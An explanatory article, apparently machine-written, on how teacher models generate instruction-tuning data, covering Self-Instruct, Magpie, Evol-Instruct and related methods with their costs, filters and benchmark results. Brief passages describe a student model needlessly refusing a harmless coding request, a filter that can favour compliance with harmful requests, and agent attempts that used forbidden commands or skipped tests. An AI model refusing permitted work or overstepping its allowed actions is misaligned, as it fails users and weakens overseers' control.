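# Synthetic instruction data generated by a teacher model without manual editing

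## What is teacher-generated instruction data, and what do people still do?

Instruction data is text used to train a language model to do what its users ask. Each item pairs an instruction, and any input it needs, with an answer. People wrote the early collections by hand. Today another language model often writes the answers, and in many collections the instructions too, without anyone correcting them afterwards.

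A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Developers first train the model by next-token prediction on a very large body of web pages, books and code, gradually adjusting its parameters to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After this stage, called pretraining, the model continues text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Given only a question, it may continue with more questions, because the web contains many lists of questions. The usual next step is supervised fine-tuning, which continues the same kind of training on instruction data.

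*Unnatural Instructions* (Honovich, Scialom and colleagues, 2022) used OpenAI's text-davinci-002 to write a large corpus of such data, and one item shows all the parts. The instruction is to decide whether some statements about an event are related as cause and effect, and to output "True" if so and "False" if not. The input is "The tornado damaged the city" and "Many people were left homeless", and the answer is "True".

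During fine-tuning the model receives the instruction and input, *x*, and the answer, a string of tokens *y*₁ to *y*ₛ. The quantity that training lowers, the loss, is minus the log-probability of the answer given the instruction:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{s} \log p_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the answer tokens before position *t*. *Towards Resource-Efficient LLMs* (2026) gives this formula for the case in which another model wrote the answer. A token that the model already gives a probability of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the sum, and a token at 0.01 adds 4.6, so low-probability tokens have most of the influence on training. The sum covers only the answer, with the instruction serving as context.

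*Building Instruction-Tuning Datasets from Human-Written Instructions with Open-Weight Large Language Models* (Ma, Mizuki and colleagues, 2025) calls the model that generates the answers the teacher model, and the model that trains on them the student model. The teacher may also write the instructions, and the student may be a copy of the teacher. A label is the answer the student is trained to reproduce. Label fidelity is the share of labels that are correct and acceptable answers to their instructions. Style drift is a shift in a corpus's wording, length, tone or format away from a reference, either across rounds of generation or from teacher to student.

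The training loss measures how closely the student matches the teacher's answers, not whether those answers are true. Write *q*(*y* | *x*) for the probability that the teacher gives answer *y* to instruction *x*, and *p*(*y* | *x*) for the student's probability. Over many examples, the student's average loss approaches −Σ *q*(*y* | *x*) log *p*(*y* | *x*). This sum is smallest when *p* = *q*, a standard result in information theory, so the student minimizes its loss by giving each answer exactly as often as the teacher does. If the teacher names the wrong capital of a country in three answers out of ten, the student with the lowest loss does too. It also uses bullet points and stock opening phrases as often as the teacher does. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (Song, 2026) describes the likelihood of the data as largely orthogonal to helpfulness, honesty and safety.

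Real students only approximate this minimum. They may be smaller than the teacher, they train on each example a few times at most, and they retain tendencies from pretraining. An error that occurs once in a million examples will usually have little effect on the student, but predicting a mistake or mannerism that recurs in thousands of answers lowers the student's loss each time.

### Why models took over the writing

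Stanford's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, March 2023) showed how little money the method needs. The team took 175 instruction-answer pairs that people had written for Self-Instruct, an earlier method of growing a corpus from a few examples, and put them into prompts for OpenAI's text-davinci-003. This produced 52,000 new instructions with answers for less than $500. Fine-tuning Meta's seven-billion-parameter LLaMA model on them took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100. In a blind comparison, the five student authors preferred Alpaca 90 times and its teacher 89 times, though they acknowledged that the test was limited in scale and diversity.

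Alpaca also inherited its teacher's short style, so its answers, like those of text-davinci-003, were typically shorter than ChatGPT's. It gave Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which has been wrong since 1974. Taori and colleagues did not trace that error, which could have come from the teacher's answers or from LLaMA's pretraining.

Later comparisons also find that generating data is cheaper than having people write it, though the human costs are estimates. *Task-Aware LLM Routing with Multi-Level Task-Profile-Guided Data Synthesis for Cold-Start Scenarios* (2026) puts the cost of generating 17,880 question-answer pairs with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 at $14.34, and the cost of writing them by hand at about $6,000. The $6,000 estimate is based on one to fifteen minutes per pair and a wage of $30 for an eight-hour day. The gap would be several times wider at wages common in rich countries.

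Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, compared human and generated preference data at equal budgets. Each item in such data holds two answers to a prompt and a mark on the better one. They fine-tuned students on the better answers, then trained them on the comparisons. A generated item cost one to two cents, and they assumed a human one cost $1.30, based on what a 2022 project paid its crowdworkers. On helpfulness, students trained on generated data did at least as well as students trained on human data at every matched budget up to $1,000. After the first few hundred dollars, however, more generated data hardly helped, and $13,000 worth of human data overtook it for two of the three models tested. On summarization, human data remained behind at every budget. Banerjee and colleagues attribute the ceiling on helpfulness to the quality of the generated data, all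 of which came from one small teacher.

Besides money, another reason for the change is that people find it difficult to invent hard and varied tasks. Honovich and colleagues argue that crowdworkers tend to fall back on predictable patterns. According to the GPT-4.1 cost comparison, even PhD-level researchers struggled to write a varied list of task types. Generation is also fast. Honovich and colleagues started with 15 examples, about an hour of human work, and generated a corpus of 68,478 items, which automatic rephrasing expanded to 240,670.

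Human-written instructions are still useful, though. Ma and colleagues took instructions that real users had typed to chatbots and had Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct answer them. They compared the resulting pairs with a corpus from the Magpie family, in which the same teacher had written both the instructions and the answers. Trained on 49,052 pairs from each, a student based on Llama-3.1-8B scored 6.20 with the human instructions and 5.61 with the generated ones on MT-Bench, which GPT-4 grades from 1 to 10. The comparison may favor the human instructions, because Ma and colleagues picked the highest-scoring pairs from a pool of about 453,000.

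By 2026 developers were using millions of teacher-written answers. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports that Nvidia fine-tuned the model on more than seven million samples, and names a teacher for most of the components. For its successor, described in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek wrote the answers to 3.7 million mathematics samples, and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B supplied another 3.5 million in competitive programming. Developers also reuse each other's data. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model whose pretraining corpus is about 70% Nvidia's public pretraining collections, which are mostly not instruction data but include some instruction-like examples and other generated text.

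### What is left for people

Manual editing means that a person corrects, rewrites or removes individual examples. Without it, people still make many decisions about the corpus, but each one affects many examples at once.

People still write or choose the seeds, which are the examples, questions or documents from outside the pipeline that generation starts from. They also write the prompts. In the chat data for *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, a model plays the user and follows hand-crafted strategies such as asking for clarification or challenging an assumption. People write the filter rules too. When the teacher's task was to repair software, Nvidia used rules to discard whole attempts that showed signs of bad practice, such as using forbidden version-control commands or changing code without ever running the tests.

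A stronger teacher does not always produce a stronger student. *Learning to Learn from Context* (2026) compares students trained on the same questions but with answers from different teachers. The strongest teacher, Kimi-K3, scored 27.0 on the benchmark CL-bench, but its student scored 19.7, the lowest of the students. Qwen3.8-2.4T, a middling teacher at 23.9, produced the best student, at 22.8. Developers may therefore get better results by trying several teachers than by picking the top-ranked model. Licences also limit the choice. OpenAI's terms for text-davinci-003 barred the development of competing models, which was one reason Taori and colleagues restricted Alpaca to academic research.

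People also do spot audits, in which they read a small part of the corpus to judge the whole and leave the items unchanged. Honovich and colleagues audited 200 random items, a sample size that limits how certain the result can be. They found 113 of them correct and trained on the corpus anyway.

Reviewing pairs to correct them is a different task with a different cost. *InstructLR* (2025), which concerns instruction data for under-resourced languages, assumes that a professional charges $0.40 to check and correct one pair. Reviewing all 50,000 pairs of a corpus costs $20,000 at that rate, and reviewing only 6,000 costs $2,400. Reviewing 200 pairs would cost $80.

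Some human checks test a filter rather than the whole corpus. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, Nvidia translated its safety data into six languages, translated each example back into English, and dropped the 10–15% whose meaning had changed too much. People then reviewed the highest- and lowest-scoring translations, without editing any, to verify that the filter was removing clear failures. Because they reviewed only the extremes, their check supports the filter but doesn't provide an error rate for the translations in between.

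Data still counts as free of manual editing if a developer rewrites a prompt or a rule and runs everything again because someone reading samples found a fault. The same is true if another model corrects the data, as in *Nemotron 3 Super*, where a small Qwen model repairs the format of translated examples.

### From seed to trained student

A generic pipeline has five steps: a seed, a new instruction, an answer, an automatic filter and training. Errors can enter at each step. The finance data in *Nemotron 3 Super* went through all five.

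The seeds were 565 questions that experts had written about the reports companies file with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Nvidia turned them into templates and filled these in for S&P 500 companies and fiscal years 2019 to 2024. The finished corpus has 366,243 pairs, an average of about 650 per seed. A badly posed seed can therefore affect hundreds of pairs, and a subject that no seed covers will probably be missing from the corpus.

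GPT-OSS-120B then paraphrased each question in up to three ways. Paraphrasing can make an instruction senseless or stop it from matching its input. Of the 200 items that Honovich and colleagues read, 4.5% had an incomprehensible instruction and 17.5% had an input that did not match the instruction. One instruction referred to a list of countries and their capitals, but the input held only a clue about a capital on two continents. The teacher answered "Istanbul, Turkey". They marked the item as incorrect because the list was missing, but they thought the answer fitted the clue and missed that the capital of Turkey is Ankara.

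GPT-OSS-120B next wrote five candidate answers to each finance question, and a larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, picked the best by numerical accuracy, financial method and logic. Errors at this step are wrong labels, which affected another 21.5% of the items in the 2022 sample. Drawing five answers helps when the teacher is sometimes right, but if all five share one misreading of a balance sheet, the judge can only pick a wrong answer.

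A smaller model then kept only pairs with a complete and substantive response, and further rules removed outliers and duplicates. This filtering can keep a wrong answer because it is complete and substantive, or remove a right one because it is unusual enough to count as an outlier. Mistakes that remain can also lead to more mistakes if the pipeline runs in a loop. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) describes such a version, in which accepted items return to the pool that supplies examples for the next prompts.

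Developers must decide how to average the loss during training, and a poor choice can skew the model even when the data is sound. If every answer token counts equally, an answer of 10,000 tokens has a hundred times the weight of one with 100. Nvidia found that a single stage of fine-tuning made its model markedly worse at giving short outputs to long inputs, so it added a second stage. This stage averages the loss within each conversation and then across conversations, so that long and short answers count equally.

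## How does a teacher write a corpus from a few seeds, or from none?

A language model trained only to continue text can still write instruction data, because it can continue a numbered list of tasks. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, a list of eight tasks and let it write the next ones. OpenAI had not fine-tuned this version to follow instructions, and it served as both teacher and student.

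### Growing a pool from 175 tasks

Wang and colleagues and their labmates wrote 175 seed tasks. Each has an instruction and one instance, meaning an input, which may be empty, and its answer. Twenty-five are classification tasks, where the answer is one of a few fixed classes, such as "positive" or "negative". The seeds form the initial pool, and a program then repeats four steps:

1. The program draws eight instructions from the pool, six by people and two by GPT-3, and numbers them under the line "Come up with a series of tasks". GPT-3 continues from number nine and has to stop before number 16, so one call yields at most seven new instructions.
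2. GPT-3 decides whether each new instruction is a classification task. Its prompt contains 31 seed instructions with the right decision beside each.
3. GPT-3 writes one or more instances for the instruction, guided by complete examples from other tasks.
4. Automatic rules remove bad items, and the rest join the pool.

By the end of the run, the seeds make up about 0.3% of the pool but still supply three quarters of the examples in every prompt. This quota keeps the later rounds close to human writing, but it also means that GPT-3 imitates the same 175 tasks throughout.

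By default, GPT-3 writes an instance's input first and then the answer, which tends to produce unbalanced classes in classification tasks. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, for example, it usually wrote grammatical sentences. Nearly all the answers would then be "no error", and a student could do well in training by always giving that answer. For classification tasks, GPT-3 therefore writes the possible classes first and then an input for each. This makes the classes more balanced, but an input may not fit its class. Wang and colleagues still list unbalanced classes among the method's problems.

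The main filter in the fourth step removes near-duplicates. It uses ROUGE-L, a measure of how much wording two texts share. The measure looks for the longest common subsequence (LCS), the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. For texts *a* and *b*, with lengths counted in words, its usual form is

$$\text{ROUGE-L}(a,b) = \frac{2 \cdot \text{LCS}(a,b)}{|a| + |b|}$$

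"Write a short poem about the sea" (seven words) and "Write a poem about the mountains" (six words) share five words in order, "write a poem about the", so their score is 10/13, or 0.77. A new instruction enters the pool only if it scores below 0.7 against every instruction already there, so whichever of these two came second would be dropped. "Compose some verses on the ocean" asks for almost the same thing as the first instruction but shares only "the" with it, so it scores 2/13, or 0.15, and would enter the pool. The filter therefore keeps the wording varied, but it can reject an instruction on a new subject because its wording is familiar, and it can let reworded duplicates through.

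Other rules discard instructions that mention images or graphs, instances whose answer only repeats the input, and instances that give different answers to the same input. The finished corpus has 52,445 instructions and 82,439 instances, and cost about $600 to generate.

Wang and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3 on the corpus and tested it on Super-NaturalInstructions, a benchmark of language tasks with human-written instructions. They used 119 tasks that the model had not trained on and scored each answer from 0 to 100 by its ROUGE-L overlap with a reference answer. Fine-tuning raised the score from 6.8 to 39.9. OpenAI's text-davinci-001, which was trained on human-written answers and private user data, scored 40.8.

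GPT-3 could not have learned new facts from its own writing. Before fine-tuning, it usually produced irrelevant, repetitive text and failed to stop at the right point, so much of the gain probably came from learning to answer the question and then stop. The effect of corpus size also suggests this. Gains on this benchmark levelled off after a few hundred instructions, and gains on 252 new tasks like those users might set, where people graded the responses, levelled off after about 16,000.

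Human data was still useful alongside the generated data. GPT-3 scored 49.5 after training on the benchmark's own human-written training tasks, and 51.6 after training on both kinds. When a stronger model rewrote all the answers, the student trained on them did 10% better on the 252 user tasks. The data had room for improvement, since a check of 200 items had found only 54% valid in every part.

### Three examples in, a fourth out

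Honovich and colleagues, working at about the same time, used fewer seeds, with 15 examples divided into five sets of three. Each prompt shows one set and ends with the heading "Example 4", and the teacher writes the fourth example. Generated examples are never reused in prompts, so an odd task cannot influence later ones. The filters remove only incomplete items, copies of the prompt and exact duplicates.

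Each example has an instruction, an input and a line of constraints, such as a list of allowed answers. The teacher generates these three parts by random sampling, for variety. It then writes the answer in a separate call, always choosing the most likely next token. When the teacher instead sampled all three parts and the answer in one pass, the student's score on Super-NaturalInstructions fell from 46.9 to 45.2.

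With so few seeds, each one has a visible effect. Students trained on data from four of the five seed sets scored between 46 and 47, but training on data from the fifth gave a score of 41.9. Only one of the three seeds in that set had any constraints, and 1,376 of the 2,000 examples generated from it had none, compared with at most 880 for any other set.

In the final step, a model rephrases every instruction in up to two freer ways, leaving the input and answer unchanged. For example, "Determine whether the given recipe is for a savory or sweet dish" becomes a casual question with the recipe in the middle of the sentence. Adding the rephrasings raised an 11-billion-parameter student's score on LMentry, a test of elementary language skills, from 42.0 to 50.7. A student trained on human-written tasks scored 34.6. On Super-NaturalInstructions, the source of all 15 seeds, rephrasing lowered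 the score from 51.9 to 49.3, and the student trained on human-written tasks scored highest, at 54.0. Imitating the seeds' format evidently helps most on tests in that format.

OpenAI had already tuned the teacher here, text-davinci-002, to follow instructions. When the original GPT-3 wrote the instructions and text-davinci-002 wrote the answers, the student's score fell only from 48.7 to 44.2. When GPT-3 wrote both, the score fell to 4.1. GPT-3's answers for Honovich and colleagues often began correctly but then ran on and repeated themselves. GPT-3 wrote usable answers in *Self-Instruct*, but Wang and colleagues prompted it differently. They showed it complete examples with answers and cut off its output as soon as it began another task.

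### Starting from an empty user turn

Examples in the prompt show the teacher what a task looks like, but the tasks it writes then stay close to those examples. *ANDES* (2026) names limited seed diversity as a common weakness of methods that expand seeds. *MAGPIE* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) generates instructions without any seeds.

A chat model receives every conversation in a fixed template, with markers showing where the user's and assistant's turns begin and end. Magpie sends the model only the marker that opens the user's turn. The model continues with what normally comes next, a user's question such as "What materials should I use to build a nest?", and then ends the turn. Magpie puts this question into the complete template, and the same model answers it. Because the model samples its words at random, repeating the call gives a new question each time.

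The method works because the model's developer fine-tuned it on many conversations in exactly this template. When the loss is computed only on the answers, fine-tuning does not directly train the model to predict questions, yet Xu and colleagues report that Magpie still works. They suggest that the models implicitly memorize what instructions look like, but they leave the mechanism open. Instruction-like examples in some pretraining corpora may also contribute.

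Some of the questions may come from the teacher's own training data. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) reports that open models readily reproduce examples from their own fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Even approximate string matching would have missed at least nine tenths of these because of trivial differences in the text. Training on a teacher's output can therefore mean training indirectly on the teacher's private data.

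The mix of questions depends on the teacher, because no person chooses it. Xu and colleagues drew a million questions from Meta's Llama-3-70B-Instruct and used a smaller Llama model to sort them. More than half were requests for information, followed by creative writing, advice, planning and mathematics. Few questions needed reasoning, and the student was weak in that area. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, a student based on Llama-3-8B scored 47.9, against 71.7 for Meta's own chat version of that model. Xu and colleagues then chose subjects themselves, using a sentence or two instead of seeds. They placed a description before the user's turn saying that the model was an assistant for, say, mathematics or code. With 150,000 extra items made this way, the score rose to 63.1.

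Xu and colleagues also compared Magpie with Self-Instruct. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct to generate 100,000 items by each method, then fine-tuned the base Llama-3-8B separately on each set. They tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval 2, where a GPT model picks the better of two answers, one from the tested model and one from GPT-4 Turbo. After a correction for answer length, the model trained on Magpie data won 20.2% of the comparisons, and the model trained on Self-Instruct data won 7.2%.

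Xu and colleagues attribute the gap to seeds that confined the questions to a few patterns. The answers probably explain part of it. In another experiment, they kept the same Magpie questions but had Qwen2-7B-Instruct answer them instead of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and the student's win rate fell from 22.7% to 15.0%. The gap between Magpie and Self-Instruct was smaller on IFEval, where a program checks whether answers obey explicit requirements. A student trained on 300,000 Magpie items met all the requirements in 36.6% of prompts, compared with 33.3% for the Self-Instruct student. Under more lenient scoring, the figures were 47.7% and 37.2%.

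A corpus generated without seeds can also be redundant. *QAQ* (2026) tested a Magpie corpus of programming tasks with about 120,000 items after a length filter. A student trained on a random quarter of the corpus did about as well as one trained on all of it, scoring 72.6 rather than 72.0 on the coding test HumanEval and 63.8 rather than 62.4 on MBPP, another coding test. *Instruction Mining From Images* (2026) extends Magpie's method to pictures by giving a model an image and an empty user turn, and having it write a question about the image.

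### Reasoning before writing the task

GPT-3 had to write each task without reasoning in writing first. Newer teachers can do this reasoning, usually called chain of thought (CoT), and *COT-SELF-INSTRUCT* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) applied it to writing tasks.

One method starts from 893 hard questions with short, checkable answers. The teacher, Qwen3-4B, sees two of them, writes a new question of similar difficulty, and solves it step by step to produce a target answer. It then answers the new question several more times without seeing the earlier steps, and the program takes the most common answer. If this differs from the target, the program drops the question, on the assumption that the target is wrong or the question is too hard. This filter kept 2,926 of 5,000 questions.

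Yu and colleagues used reinforcement learning, not supervised fine-tuning, to train the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, which had only been pretrained. The student writes its own solutions and receives a reward when the final answer matches the target. If the target is wrong, the student is rewarded for wrong solutions, but it never copies the teacher's wording. The table gives average scores on three mathematics tests and one science test.

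| Training questions | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 36.1 |
| The seed questions themselves | 893 | 44.6 |
| Self-Instruct, no reasoning | 5,000 | 42.7 |
| Self-Instruct, reasoning for the answer only | 5,000 | 49.5 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 5,000 | 53.0 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, after the vote | 2,926 | 57.2 |
| CoT-Self-Instruct, after the vote, more data | 10,000 | 58.7 |

Reasoning about the answer raised the score by 6.8 points, and reasoning about the question as well added 3.5 more. The vote added another 4.2 with fewer questions. Quantity alone doesn't explain the advantage over the seeds, because 893 generated questions that passed the vote still gave a score of 54.2.

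Solving the question while writing it had no benefit by itself. When the teacher used reasoning to write a question but answered it separately, the unfiltered score was 53.4, about the same as 53.0. The early solution is useful because the program can compare it with the majority vote. When the teacher wrote its target without reasoning, only 646 of 5,000 targets agreed with the majority.

Most of the improvement depended on the teacher, Qwen3-4B, being better than the student, Qwen3-4B-Base, which has had less training. When the base model supplied the answers instead, CoT-Self-Instruct questions gave 42.5 and Self-Instruct questions gave 42.2. The vote also cannot detect a mistake that the teacher makes consistently.

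For open-ended requests, which have no single answer to vote on, the teacher lists what two real users' prompts have in common, plans a new prompt and writes it. Yu and colleagues sampled answers to each new prompt, scored them with a reward model (a model trained to rate answers), and kept prompts whose worst answer still scored well. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on pairs of better and worse answers. Its average win rate on two chat benchmarks was 54.7% with these prompts and 50.7% with real users' prompts after similar filtering. Without filtering, the generated prompts gave 53.9%, a version with only brief reasoning gave 46.6%, and plain Self-Instruct gave 47.4%.

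### Filling users' questions from documents

A corpus can also take its answers from existing text. *Towards Efficient and Effective Alignment of Large Language Models* (2025) describes instruction backtranslation, in which a model generates an instruction that a web passage could answer. Many passages contain off-topic material or read badly as answers. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) generates both answers to questions and questions for answers.

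In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) also took their questions from people. They collected about 21.5 million queries from chat logs, search engines, forums and other sources. They filtered these and used a small model to replace the specific parts with labelled gaps, which produced about 18 million templates. One template is a question about the effects of a condition, with a gap for the condition's name.

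A second model matches each document with six templates that can be filled in and answered from the document's text. A third model fills in the templates and marks the passages to copy for the answer. Patel and colleagues required copied text to make up at least 80% of each answer, to limit what the model could invent. An LLM judge then grades each pair from 1 to 5, and the program keeps those that score at least 4, which leaves more than a billion pairs.

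Copying from a document helps keep the teacher from inventing facts, but the answer can only be as good as the document. One published example uses a message from a mailing list for people with insulin pumps. The completed question asks what effects diabetes has. The answer lists gum disease, dry mouth and tooth loss, all copied from the message, including a misspelled medical term. It leaves out effects on the eyes, kidneys and nerves because the message was about teeth.

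The documents also affect which questions appear. Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, supplied about half of the original queries but at most 1% of the finished instructions. A collection of search-engine questions supplied 14% of the queries and about half of the instructions. In the larger of two tests, the number of distinct templates used grew roughly as the number of documents to the power 0.24, so ten times as many documents would add about 74% more templates. Only 0.58% of the instructions were about mathematics, and 0.25% were about code.

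Patel and colleagues pretrained models of 1.8 billion parameters from scratch on 300 billion tokens, either of ordinary documents or of pairs made from the same documents. On MixEval, which tests knowledge and reasoning, the model trained on documents scored 24.0 and the model trained on pairs scored 33.0. The best rival method of turning documents into questions scored 27.1. With seven billion parameters, the document model scored 33.0 on MixEval and the pair model 42.6, but the document model scored slightly higher on MT-Bench-101, which grades replies to realistic requests, at 4.4 to 4.3 out of 10.

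Patel and colleagues tested the models straight after pretraining. A developer would normally fine-tune the document model on instructions before using it, which might narrow the gap. The lead over the rival methods is better evidence for the design, because the rival models were also trained on questions and answers.

### Where new information enters

The designs differ in what they take from outside the teacher.

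| Design | Outside material | Source of the questions | Source of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | 175 tasks | Teacher, imitating eight tasks | Teacher |
| Unnatural Instructions | 15 examples | Teacher, imitating three examples | Teacher |
| Magpie | None, or a short description of the subject | Teacher | Teacher |
| CoT-Self-Instruct | 893 questions, or about 4,000 user prompts | Teacher, after studying two seeds | Teacher, with its own majority as a check |
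| FineInstructions | About 18 million user queries, and web documents | Users, with gaps filled from documents | Mostly copied from documents |

A standard result, the data-processing inequality, limits what each design can achieve. Let *F* be the facts about the world, *W* the teacher's weights (its learned parameters), *S* everything that comes from outside, including prompts and filter rules, and *D* the finished corpus. A program makes *D* from *W*, *S* and random numbers, so

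$$I(F; D) \le I(F; W, S)$$

where *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Random sampling can make a corpus more varied, but it cannot add facts. When *S* is almost empty, as in Magpie, ten million items contain no fact that is missing from the teacher's weights.

The student may still gain a great deal, because the teacher's weights may contain information that its own weights lack. The inequality also doesn't account for the work of drawing conclusions. The answer to a mathematics problem follows from rules that the teacher has already learned, and reasoning and voting can produce answers that a single quick attempt would miss. These methods don't help with facts that were missing from the teacher's training data. If a corpus has to cover a new law or a company's internal procedures, the developer must supply them through seeds, prompts or documents.

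## How does instruction evolution make tasks harder?

Instructions that a model invents from a few seeds tend to be easy. When five people rated difficulty from 1 to 10, a sample of Alpaca's instructions averaged 3.15, while a sample from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users, averaged 4.55. In instruction evolution, a model rewrites easy instructions, round by round, into harder or rarer ones. The best-known method, Evol-Instruct, comes from *WizardLM* (2023), a Microsoft paper. Xu, Sun and colleagues (2024) later expanded the paper for a conference and added the ratings above.

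### Six rewriting prompts

In each round, a program takes every instruction in the pool and picks one of six prompts at random, with equal probability. Five of them ask a model for a harder version, which the paper calls in-depth evolving:

- **Add constraints:** add one more requirement.
- **Deepen:** ask about the subject in greater depth or breadth.
- **Concretize:** replace general concepts with more specific ones.
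- **Add reasoning steps:** if a little thought is enough to solve the task, explicitly request several steps.
- **Complicate the input:** attach data that the answer has to use, such as a table, code or an XML file.

The remaining prompt, for in-breadth evolving, calls for a brand-new instruction in the same domain that is rarer than the old one but similar in length and difficulty.

The first four prompts in the list share most of their wording. The model has to make the instruction "a bit harder" for systems such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, keep it reasonable for people, preserve any table or code, and add only 10 to 20 words. Xu, Sun and colleagues set the word limit because they expected a student trained on a corpus full of extremely complex instructions to generalize worse. The prompt for complicating the input has no word limit and includes worked examples. One turns a single line about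 fetching XML data into a long question with the data and faulty code attached.

The probability that an instruction goes four rounds without the in-breadth prompt is (5/6)⁴, or 48%. So if every rewrite succeeds, about half of all chains switch to a different question at least once.

The same model then answers the new instruction without access to the earlier versions or any worked solution. Evolution makes the instructions harder without improving the model's ability to answer them.

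This chain is an illustration, not an item from the corpus:

| Round | Operation | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Name some ways to save water at home. |
| 1 | Add constraints | Name five ways to save water at home that cost nothing and need no permission from a landlord. |
| 2 | Concretize | Name five ways for a family of four in a rented apartment to save water in the kitchen and bathroom that cost nothing and need no permission from the landlord. |
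| 3 | Add reasoning steps | The same, plus: Estimate how many liters each one saves per week, rank them, and show your working. |
| 4 | Complicate the input | The same, plus two weeks of water meter readings and a request to give each saving as a share of weekly use. |

If the program had drawn the in-breadth prompt in round 4, the model would have replaced the family's problem with a rarer one, perhaps about rationing fresh water on a long sailing trip. Round 3 also makes the answer less reliable because the instruction gives no flow rates or shower times, so the teacher has to assume them. An answer with unrealistic assumptions could still pass all of Evol-Instruct's filters.

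### What the filters remove

The program discards a rewrite in any of four cases:

1. ChatGPT judges that the new instruction has the same constraints, depth and breadth as the old one.
2. The answer contains the word "sorry" and has fewer than 80 words.
3. The answer consists only of punctuation and stop words, which are very common words such as "the".
4. The rewrite contains phrases copied from the prompt, such as "given prompt".

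The old instruction then returns to the pool unchanged and gets another try in the next round.

None of these rules checks whether the answer is correct or the instruction makes sense. They also seem to have removed few rewrites. Four rounds on 52,000 instructions can add at most 208,000 new ones. The final collection has about 250,000, so it must include the originals and, if the rounded figures are accurate, about 95% of the possible rewrites.

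The "sorry" rule treats a short apology as a sign that the rewrite failed, which is sometimes correct. In an example from *Automatic Instruction Evolving for Large Language Models* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2024), the original task was to classify a dog, a cat and an ant. The rewrite required seven categories but omitted the list of animals, and the model's response contained an apology and a request for the list.

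Good answers can also contain "sorry". The teacher model's response may include a brief apology when it declines a dangerous request or cannot provide today's weather. A condolence note or a reply to an unhappy customer may include the word because the user wanted an apology. The rule removes all of these answers if they are short.

The filter keeps short refusals out of the corpus, but each request gets up to four tries, which favors compliance with harmful requests. If a teacher gives a short apology 80% of the time and complies the other 20%, the chance that at least one compliant answer enters the corpus is 1 − 0.8⁴, or 59%. Only the original Alpaca items, which did not pass through the filter, could still supply short apologetic refusals.

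The filtering rule keeps refusals that are long or don't contain the word "sorry". In one published comparison, an Alpaca student that the WizardLM team had retrained on ChatGPT's answers was asked to write a simple version control system, which tracks changes to files. It replied "As an AI language model, I cannot write code" and gave a ten-point outline. The rule would keep a training answer like this. It could therefore make a student less likely to refuse harmful requests while still leaving some needless refusals of harmless ones. Xu, Sun and colleagues did not measure either effect.

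### Did the harder instructions help?

The full run started from Alpaca's 52,000 instructions and used gpt-3.5-turbo, then the model behind ChatGPT, as the teacher. Xu, Sun and colleagues sampled its answers at a temperature of 1 and a top-p of 0.9, which leaves the choice of words fairly random. The run took 624,000 calls, or 12 per original instruction. To check how evolution affected difficulty, they had people and two models rate 600 instructions.

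| Rater | Alpaca | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | ShareGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.15 | 5.51 | 5.86 | 6.49 | 6.82 | 4.55 |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 4.68 | 4.90 | 5.37 | 5.54 | 4.31 |
| GPT-3.5 | 3.00 | 5.48 | 6.35 | 6.84 | 7.08 | 4.63 |

After one round, all three raters gave the evolved instructions higher difficulty scores than real users' instructions. The human scores rose by 2.36 points in the first round and by 1.31 over the next three combined. The model raters were prompted to judge "difficulty and complexity", so they may also have given muddled instructions high scores.

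In the 2023 version, the team trained WizardLM by fine-tuning LLaMA-7B on 70,000 randomly chosen items, to match the 70,000 ShareGPT conversations used to train Vicuna, a rival student model. The team collected 218 test instructions covering 29 skills from open-source projects, online platforms and forums. Ten annotators ranked the models' answers without knowing which model had written them. WizardLM's win rate was 12.4 percentage points higher than Vicuna's on this test, and 3.8 points higher on 80 instructions from Vicuna's developers.

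Against ChatGPT, its teacher, WizardLM won 28.0% of the comparisons and lost 40.8%. On the hardest instructions, rated 8 or above, it won 42.9% and lost 35.0%. It would be surprising for a student to beat its teacher on hard questions after copying the teacher's answers, and the evidence is weak. If each of *n* instructions counts as one comparison, the difference between the share won, *p*₁, and the share lost, *p*₂, has a standard error of

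$$\sqrt{\frac{p_1 + p_2 - (p_1 - p_2)^2}{n}}$$

The hardest group was only part of the 218-instruction test. Even if it had included all 218 instructions, the 7.9-point lead would have a 95% margin of error of about 12 points either way, though several annotators per instruction would narrow this somewhat.

Unlike the annotators, GPT-4 rated ChatGPT higher on the hard instructions. The team attributed the difference to people liking tidy formatting and giving extra credit for code that ran. The 2024 version no longer includes the claim of a win over ChatGPT on the hardest instructions.

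The Evol-Instruct team built its own test because earlier ones had few hard instructions. Its instructions came from real users rather than from Evol-Instruct, which makes the test fairer. But the team decided what a varied and difficult test should contain while developing a method to produce data with those same qualities. The test can therefore show that the method achieves what the team wanted, but not that it makes a better assistant in general. Vicuna's test has a similar problem, since its developers may have chosen instructions that suited their own model.

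The 2024 version adds eight benchmarks from other groups and several ablations, experiments that each change one part of the method. All the students below started from LLaMA-13B. The average covers the eight outside benchmarks and the team's own test.

| Training data | Average | GSM8K (mathematics) | HumanEval (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70,000 Alpaca-style instructions, answered by ChatGPT | 43.4 | 8.4 | 9.2 |
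| 70,000 ShareGPT conversations (Vicuna) | 54.6 | 24.3 | 12.5 |
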